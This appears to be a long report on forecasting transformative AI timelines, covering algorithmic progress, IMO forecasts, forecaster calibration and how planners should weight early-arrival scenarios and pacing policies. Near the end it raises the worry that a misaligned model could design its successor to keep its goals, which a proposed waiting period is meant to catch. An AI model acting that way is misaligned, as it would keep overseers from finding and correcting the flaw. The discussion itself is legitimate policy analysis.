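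Google DeepMind reported that AI was writing most of its production code, but that its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and a larger investment by the organization. Then, at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

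Both statements could be true. If finding improvements gets harder every year, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up. A great deal may also have changed at Google in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu's statement may have been less precise than the one in the October report.

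A strong feedback loop across the field should eventually make Epoch's index curve upward, but in September the index was still rising in a straight line. The index covers only models that the public can use, so the companies would see a change first. The planner can reasonably bring her steady-progress date forward a little because of METR's report, but it is too soon to assume that every company has doubled its pace or that the pace will double again.

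### Many small improvements or a few large ones

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that AI's abilities have grown in recent years mainly because of better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test their ideas. If he is right, a shortage of chips around 2030 would slow progress less directly than Ord's argument assumed, though it could still mean fewer experiments.

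Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Epoch AI calculates from its index that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. These higher figures are weaker evidence of how fast the best models improve, because matching an ability someone else has demonstrated should be easier than reaching it first.

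In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure from earlier research. They tested important inventions on small models and could explain a gain of less than ten times. Adding other inventions from the research literature brought the total to less than 100 times, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

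Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the gain in efficiency to the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older design, the LSTM, grows as models get larger. Suppose a new design is three times as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. After five such increases, it will be 96 times as efficient. Taking this effect into account, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the Transformer.

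The other large step was correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, until 2022 developers followed a rule known as "Kaplan scaling", after Jared Kaplan, and made their models too big and trained them on too little text. DeepMind's researchers found a better balance and used it to train a model called Chinchilla.

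The Transformer was a breakthrough, but its effects mostly looked like gradual progress. Researchers found it in 2017, and most of the benefit came over the following years, as companies built computers large enough to use it fully. A small test in 2017 would have made it look much less important than it was. An idea of this kind therefore belongs mainly in the planner's curve for steady progress.

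The next such idea might take effect more suddenly, because the computers needed to run it already exist. A company could apply it at full scale within months, much as the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic used 16 years of improvements in aircraft at once. At Epoch's rate of a sixfold gain per year, a 96-fold gain would equal about two and a half years of algorithmic progress. That would be the largest jump in the short history of the index, but it wouldn't bring the planner's 2040 date forward to the present. To save 13 years at the same rate, a new method would have to be 13 billion times as efficient. A breakthrough that transformed the world at once would almost certainly have to do something that today's methods can't do at any scale, as Byrnes expects.

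The planner can also make a rough estimate from the record. Language models have had perhaps three large steps since 2017 (the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models), or about one every three years. The step to reasoning models was worth nine months on Epoch's index, so she might assume that every large step is worth at least that much. If the chance that a step reaches a given size is inversely proportional to that size, about 6% of large steps will be worth 13 years or more, and the annual chance of one that big is about 2%. If the chance is inversely proportional to the *square* of the size, the annual chance is only 0.1%. Her 3% is above both figures, but three examples are far too few to show which of the two is closer to the truth.

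## How forecasts of unlikely AI events have turned out

The record of language models is too short to show whether the planner's 3% is too high or too low, but she can also look at how other people's small probabilities for AI events turned out. The best case to study is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because several people published odds on it years before it happened.

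### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question was when an AI would reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which students write full proofs for six hard problems and about 8% win gold. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

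Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the same event after failing to find a bet that would test their larger disagreement about gradual progress. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, sets out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest reached gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% at most. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. No money was at stake. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit as a forecaster if an AI reached gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

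Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He gave a higher chance to gold because four correct solutions are sometimes enough, and the problems in one of the four contests might happen to suit a machine.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems ran for two to three days. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems from their original wording within the time limit, earning 35 points and a gold medal (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model got the same score, without tools or internet access according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.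 Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to score all 42 points, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. An investor then gave the problems to four other models and reported that all four scored 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

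By the summer of 2025, an IMO gold medal for AI was no longer unlikely. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that an AI had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, argued that the result was mainly a gain in reliability. Five of the 2025 problems were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000, so a slightly better model and a much better one could both have scored 35. The superforecasters had underestimated three years of fast progress. Their mistake is a reason to expect gradual progress to be faster than people think, but it is not an example of the sudden breakthrough covered by the planner's 3%.

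### How much one surprise decides

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two forecasters change by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave 16% to an AI reaching gold and Christiano gave 8%, so the ratio was 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. The stakes were one bit because one bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor.

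| Weight on Yudkowsky before | After gold | If there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Someone who started out trusting Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him twice as much. Reversing the original odds would take four such wins in a row on unrelated events.

Christiano at first wrote that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, which is probably too much. A reader objected that neither had put much effort into the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move even odds to only 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote.

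He also wrote down in advance that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Since he thought gold unlikely, its absence should have lowered the 25% only to about 24%. He warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated proof and there was almost no trend to extend.

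The 2022 tournament offers more evidence, since its participants also forecast AI scores on three other tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
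| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the events as unrelated, and all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general. If they amount to a single surprise, the averages are a better guide, and they favor the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between these, probably nearer 2.5 to 1. Over all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

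One likely reason for the superforecasters' low numbers is that they expected spending to grow slowly. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that they expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI used a range of 34–91%. Over five years, spending would less than double at the superforecasters' rates but grow 4 to 26 times at Epoch AI's. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI had already spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. A planner who hears a very low probability should ask what the forecasters assumed about money and computing power, because she can check those assumptions long before the event.

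### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected AI to progress faster than it did. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old predictions for Open Philanthropy and found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

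The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of about 13 to 30 years that ended in 1989. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24 in the 11 years between forecasts, and both ranges were far too narrow. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a safer range of "five to 500 years" in 1977, but it was too wide to be much use for planning.

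Some of the most famous predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in much manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

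A 1972 survey is a fairer sample of opinion than the famous quotations. Of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected AI at the level of a human adult within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first group's forecasts had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, so more than half of the forecasts were too early. But nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected a wait of over 20 years, longer than the quotations would suggest.

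Skeptics have had successes too. In a companion review of timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. One standard he proposed was AI that could match a typical worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, even at 10,000 times the cost. He was right, since the ten years ended in 2026 and AI still can't do the work of a nurse or a plumber. But his 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, so if he split the remaining 30% evenly, he gave such AI only about a 15% chance of arriving by now. The fact that it hasn't arrived is therefore weak evidence that his forecast was good.

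Recent forecasts of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 are harder to judge. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

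As of December 2026, part of that description fits. AI can solve every problem at the Olympiad, and it can finish many long programming tasks alone. But when Epoch AI tried leading models on its own work, none met the standard for an employee. The scenario *AI 2027* places its most dramatic events in 2027, so it hasn't clearly failed or succeeded either. These forecasts may be a year or several years too early, a much smaller error than Simon's 30 years. Anyone who read them as dates for *transformative* AI has been wrong so far, because nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened.

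### How ten likely steps become 0.4%

Another way to get a very small probability is to multiply many larger ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. They wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Their threshold is higher than this report's definition of transformative AI, since it requires that AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies are using it on a large scale.

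| Step by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
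| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions don't stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Nobody can estimate the chance of a future invention to within ten percentage points, and errors of that size compound quickly when they are in the same direction. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 11%, but a forecaster who puts each at 70% will get 3%.

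The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 50% chance at each. The average chance for each step is 70%, and multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of completing all ten. The true chance is about 17%, nearly all of it from the easy world. Using conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set out to do, solves this in principle, but the forecaster has to keep raising the estimates with each assumed success. Nine successes would almost prove that the world is easy, so the tenth step should get 90%. It takes discipline to give that estimate to a step that looks like a 70% chance on its own.

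A breakthrough could complete several steps at once. The kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, which learns quickly and runs on very little hardware, would complete the first, second, third and fifth. In the table, those four steps have a combined chance of 1.8%, and the other six have a combined chance of 23%. A 10% chance of finding such an algorithm in time would raise the total from 0.4% to about 2.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allow for this, since they think AI might need far less computing power than a brain and that chip production would then be easy. Still, a single running total makes it hard to see how much of the remaining probability depends on one discovery.

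Any probability this small also depends on trust in the method behind it. If the planner thought there was a 10% chance that the ten-step method was badly wrong, and that the real probability would then be 20%, her overall estimate would be 2.4%, with 2 percentage points coming from the chance that the method was wrong.

The method is still useful because it makes forecasters say what has to happen after the algorithm exists, which people with early dates often skip. The last five steps multiply to 38%, so on these estimates even someone certain that the technology would work should doubt that it would transform the economy by 2043. The planner may have left wars and regulation out of her 2040 date. The table also lets people find where they disagree. A critic who thinks running costs will certainly fall far enough can replace 16% with 100% and see that the total is still only 2.5%.

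### Whether forecasters can be trusted on small numbers

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. Checking this takes many events. If someone gave 3% to each of 100 unrelated events that really had a 6% chance, three or fewer would still happen about one time in seven, and the forecaster would look well calibrated. Nobody has a record of 100 unrelated breakthroughs in AI, so nobody can show that the planner's 3% should be 1% or 6%.

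Recent forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests have mostly been too late. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that the average Metaculus date for general AI also moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, though this shift doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong. A planner can reasonably expect AI to pass the next hard test sooner than a cautious panel of forecasters predicts.

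Forecasts of transformative effects aren't necessarily too late as well. Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated AI but overestimated technologies that need factories and customers. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters predicted and a sixtieth of what the experts predicted. Several large car companies said they would have self-driving cars on the market by 2021, but Allyn-Feuer correctly predicted in 2016 that they would not. Transformative AI depends on both performance on tests and factories, so the two kinds of error could partly cancel out.

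A good record on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the risks of the next century. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. That supports using trends for the planner's curve for gradual progress, but such a formula can't predict a breakthrough that departs from those trends.

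Many early AI researchers believed that a program good enough to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence. They got the date wrong, and they also misjudged what success would mean, since the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. Today's models are far more general, and their mathematical ability carries over to programming and science. But perfect Olympiad scores in July 2026 didn't transform the economy, so the planner still has to estimate separately how long it takes to get from passing a test to changing the world.

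## How much weight a small early probability deserves in decisions

The planner has to allocate this year's budget even if nobody can tell her whether her 3% should be 1% or 6%. As a shortcut, she could plan for a single date from her distribution. With both routes included, her median is early 2037 and the most likely year is around 2033.

The chance that transformative AI arrives in 2033 is only about 6%, so a plan that works only if it arrives that year will almost certainly fail. Planning around the median can also mislead, though less obviously. A nine-year project started now would finish more than a year before the median, yet AI would have about a 45% chance of arriving first.

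Ord compares the problem to that of a mayor whose town is next to a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the eruption is ten years away, a town that only planned an evacuation will have wasted its chance to build the earthworks. The mayor can't justify choosing the more convenient date by pointing to an expert who finds it credible. She also can't wait for the experts to agree, since that may not happen until the eruption starts.

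### Probability times leverage

A better rule is to weight each scenario by its probability times its leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work changes the outcome in that scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives early, and a dollar does five times as much good if AI arrives early as it does if AI arrives late. The early case scores 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 and the late case scores 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the early case gets 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 36%, of the weight. It gets more than half only if its leverage is more than nine times that of the late case.

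| Chance of early arrival | Weight with 5 times the leverage | Weight with 10 times the leverage | Leverage needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% | 99 |
| 3% | 13% | 24% | 32 |
| 10% | 36% | 53% | 9 |
| 20% | 56% | 71% | 4 |

A planner gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Her work would have five times as much effect in that case as it would otherwise, so the early case deserves more than half her attention, even though it probably won't happen.

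Leverage is higher in the early case partly because few people are working on the problem yet. If 2,000 people now work on preventing AI catastrophes, 10,000 will do so by the late 2030s, and each doubling of the workforce brings the same benefit, then one extra person does five times as much good if AI comes early. But an early arrival also leaves less time to finish projects. If half of the useful projects would take too long, the leverage falls to 2.5 and the weight on the early case drops from 36% to 22%.

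The stakes may also be higher if progress is sudden. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that the stakes more than made up for a discount such as "10% chance that this is relevant". He expected AI to be good for the world on the whole, but thought the risks would be greater if a few conceptual advances improved it quickly and unexpectedly, because society would have less time to adapt.

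A planner doesn't have high leverage over every sudden breakthrough. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from an algorithm nobody has found, a lot of today's work on language models might not help at all. The planner should estimate her leverage separately for a breakthrough that comes from a missing idea and one that comes from a feedback loop inside a large company, where she at least knows whom to talk to.

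People argue much more about the probability of early arrival than about leverage, even though leverage is often less certain. With a leverage of 5, changing the probability from 8% to 12% raises the weight on the early case from 30% to 41%. With the probability fixed at 10%, changing the leverage from 2 to 20 raises that weight from 18% to 69%.

### Why to spread the money

A weight of 36% doesn't automatically mean 36% of the budget. If every dollar did as much good as the one before it, the planner should spend everything on the late case, because its 0.9 is more than the early case's 0.5. In practice the first dollars pay for the best projects and later ones for weaker projects, so at some point it makes sense to switch to the early case.

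Suppose she has $10 million, and each doubling of the money spent on a scenario brings the same benefit. The best split then matches the weights, with $3.6 million for the early case and $6.4 million for the late one. If returns diminish more slowly, so that the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the early case should get only about $2.4 million. Either way she funds both cases, but the exact split depends on how quickly returns diminish, which she can only estimate roughly.

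She also has to account for what other funders spend. If they already spend $45 million on each case, the best split of the combined $100 million is still $36 million for the early case and $64 million for the late one, so her whole $10 million should go to the late case. If they spend $10 million on the early case and $80 million on the late one, all of hers should go to the early case. Putting all her money into one case can therefore improve the overall portfolio.

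Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little about early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much, and that some are betting on it rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that nobody can see the full range of their work. One reader of his essay disagreed. In the reader's experience, reports on problems other than alignment almost never discuss how to solve those problems if AI comes soon, and too few people are trying to slow AI down.

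They could both be describing the same people. Someone who talks constantly about early dates may still be writing a report that will take years to influence anyone, so the planner should sort projects by when they would have an effect, not by the dates their authors expect.

### Slow projects and the case against them

Ord's main advice to people who worry about AI is to keep some slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and gain much influence. Since he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

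This is a little generous, because a book doesn't have its full effect on the day it becomes influential. If its benefits built up evenly over the following five years and stopped when AI arrived, the planner's distribution would leave it with about 64% of its value. But a slow project's advantage over the alternatives often far outweighs that loss. A ten-year project that keeps half its value is worth doing if its full value is more than twice that of something she could finish immediately.

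Ord mentions Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and is glad he went ahead. Both show how slow work can grow, but most new organizations and books do much less well. The planner should use the average result of projects like hers, including the failures, before deciding that a slow project is worth several fast ones.

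He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after considering AI timelines, and otherwise they should switch to something faster.

Another reader accepted Ord's wide distribution but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Full automation of AI research is a lower threshold than Ord's, though it could quickly lead to his. If the early case has a 50% chance and five times the leverage, it gets 83% of the weight, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will advance.

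The reader's other argument doesn't depend on such high probabilities. The reader expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well if AI comes soon. Suppose early-focused work keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, and late-focused work keeps 20% of its value if AI comes early. The table uses these figures with the original 10% chance of early arrival and five times the leverage.

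| Work aimed at | Expected value from the early case | Expected value from the late case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Late arrival | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Early-focused work comes out slightly ahead here, even though the early case has only 36% of the weight. If early-focused work kept 50% of its value instead of 60%, it would fall behind.

Some kinds of work transfer better than others. Better security for AI companies would probably be useful in both 2028 and 2038, but a close relationship with the current US administration would not. Ord points out that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different balance of power between the US and China, and much stronger public feeling about AI. The technology could also change. Karnofsky long doubted that technical safety work would be relevant to AI built decades later. He changed his mind in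 2016 partly because this objection is weaker if AI comes within 20 years. By the same reasoning, technical work aimed at today's models may not transfer well if AI needs new ideas in the 2030s.

The reply is therefore strongest for people who can do useful work now that doesn't depend on current politics or methods, and weaker for someone with a rare chance to build an institution. The reader was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should aim to make a good future better instead of preventing a disaster, and that such work has more leverage if timelines are longer. The reader didn't agree with either claim, but was very uncertain about both.

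Ord recommends that people specialize and that the community as a whole cover the full range of dates, so no one person has to hedge against all of them. A civil servant who could reach a senior post in ten years shouldn't leave because AI might arrive first, and a researcher who could get a useful result this year shouldn't start a ten-year project just for balance.

### How fast to spend

For a funder who expects AI in 2037, even a modest chance of it arriving in any given year can cancel out the benefit of investing money until it is needed. Suppose investments grow by 5% a year and the money is useless once AI arrives. If the chance of arrival in a given year is 4%, a dollar kept for another year is worth 1.05 × 0.96, or about $1.01 on average. If the chance is 6%, it is worth about 99 cents.

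Diminishing returns are a reason for funders not to spend all their money at once, since there may be only so many good projects this year. In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled how fast funders should spend. In their model, funders can invest their money or use it to build up research and influence, which help only if they exist when AGI arrives. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases, depending mostly on AGI timelines.

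Ignoring investment growth, a funder who spends 5% a year still has 77% of the money after five years, whereas one who spends 35% a year has only 12%. Forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, which favors spending rates at the higher end of this range. But a funder who sees a real chance that AI will arrive late still has a reason to keep some money, because they will know more in 2030 about which projects work.

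### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

The rule of multiplying probability by leverage has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic powers to repay $1 billion. For a person who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is true, the expected repayment is $1,000. If she says the chance is only one in a billion, the stranger can raise the offer to $1 trillion, and the expected repayment is $1,000 again.

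A planner who multiplies probability by leverage without questioning the estimates could be exploited. If she gave a scenario a one-in-a-billion chance and a trillion times the usual leverage, it would get 99.9% of the weight. Anyone with a sufficiently dramatic story could then redirect her budget.

Karnofsky had used this objection against earlier arguments for working on AI risk. In 2016 he still held that failing to prove a probability is very low doesn't show that it is reasonably high. But he distinguished estimates based on guesswork and a wish to avoid overconfidence from estimates based on an investigation that would be hard to improve on, and he put his own 10% in the second group. He thought that lowering it would take new information or at least another 6 to 12 months of investigation.

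His distinction matters because probabilities assigned from ignorance can add up to more than 100%. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to every story about the end of the world that she can't refute. If she hears 200 such stories, and only one of them can come true, her probabilities add up to 200%. Investigating a story has to be able to lower its probability as well as raise it.

A long investigation doesn't guarantee a sound estimate, however. Karnofsky acknowledged that his foundation might be in an "echo chamber" with its closest advisers. The foundation spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers it approached. It met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very skeptical declined to talk. Approaching these researchers was better than asking only friends, but the conversations that didn't happen might have been the most useful.

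Chances between 1% and 10% are too large for the objection to apply in its usual form. People routinely act on chances like these. US rules, for example, require flood insurance for many mortgages on homes with a 1% chance of flooding each year. With five times the leverage, a scenario with a 1% chance gets 5% of the planner's attention and one with a 10% chance gets 36%, so most of her attention still goes to other scenarios. A scenario with a 1% chance would need 99 times the leverage to get half her attention, and she should ask for very good evidence before accepting a figure like that.

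Her estimate of 3% a year is less solid than Karnofsky's 10%. The history of technology supports a few tenths of a percent at most, and the rest depends on arguments specific to AI that new evidence could easily change. But even 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, a risk that a careful person would still consider.

The objection to acting on very small probabilities is stronger when applied to the chance that one donor's money makes the difference. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, and in that case a $1 million grant has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The grant then has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. One answer is to judge all such grants together. If AI came early, a thousand of them would have about a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, assuming additional grants weren't much less effective. A reasonable government might pay for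 that. But this answer works only if the 1-in-100,000 figure has some basis, and that figure is usually much harder to investigate than when AI will arrive.

### What acting early can cost

The simplest cost of acting on a small probability is wasted money. Suppose an emergency plan costs $1 million and would prevent $30 million of damage if AI arrives within three years. The plan is worth buying if the probability of that arrival is above about 3.3%. The planner puts it at about 10%, so she should buy the plan even though she will probably not need it. Karnofsky accepted a similar risk, since he thought preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy and early work might look like a poor use of resources.

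Fear of looking foolish can distort the decision to start a long project. Ord notes that people imagine regretting years spent on a project that AI suddenly made obsolete. They seem to dread that more than the opportunity they would miss by not starting if AI takes 20 years to arrive, but a bad outcome doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

People who warn of an event also lose credibility when it doesn't happen. Even if someone is right that the chance is 10% each year, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without the event, and by then many people will have stopped listening. Naming a year makes this worse. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects this problem with the scenario *AI 2027*, because it was meant as an illustration but many media outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

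One of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. A reader thought a later date would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. A later date would probably have protected the authors' reputation better, but it might have made the warning feel less urgent to people who needed to act. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That message is short enough to remember, and it wouldn't be proved false if 2027 passed without transformative AI.

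Publicizing AI risk can do harm even when the warning is right. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that it would lead to exaggerated media coverage, and then to regulation that came too soon or made things worse. He also worried that AI researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to the whole subject. He thought regulation at the time would slow down useful systems that posed few risks. The systems of 2026 are far more dangerous, so this worry is now a weaker reason for delay.

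The most serious drawback is that work meant to prepare for AI can make it arrive sooner. Anthropic's strategy is to build advanced AI carefully and pressure its rivals to match its safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei says it works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company makes its rivals race to superintelligence as well as to better practices, and that its own practices are still "woefully inadequate".

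Speeding up AI does the most damage if transformative AI is already close, which is the possibility that makes people hurry. Bringing it forward by six months removes a sixth of the time left to prepare if it is three years away, but only a fortieth if it is 20 years away. A planner who funds an AI company because she fears early arrival should therefore give early arrival the same weight when she counts the harm from any acceleration. Amodei can correctly point out that others would build powerful AI without Anthropic, but they might do so later.

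### Measures that depend on capability

A planner can avoid some of these costs by tying a policy to what AI can do instead of to a date. Suppose a government passed a law requiring outside tests of advanced AI from the end of 2031. On the planner's distribution, transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving before then. If it arrived in 2050 instead, companies would pay for many years of unneeded tests. A law that applied once AI reached a specified level of ability would avoid both problems, provided someone could measure that level.

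Companies and their employees have been moving toward such measures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It called for an "option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up.

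In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring a company that builds a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

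Waiting two or three months before a model begins work on the next generation could be useful even if it barely delayed transformative AI. Ord worries that a misaligned model could design its successor to keep the same goals, so that one bad model would corrupt every later one. The wait would give people a chance to find the problem first, though whether it is long enough depends on how good the tests are.

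As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The six waits would then delay loss of control by only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

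In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

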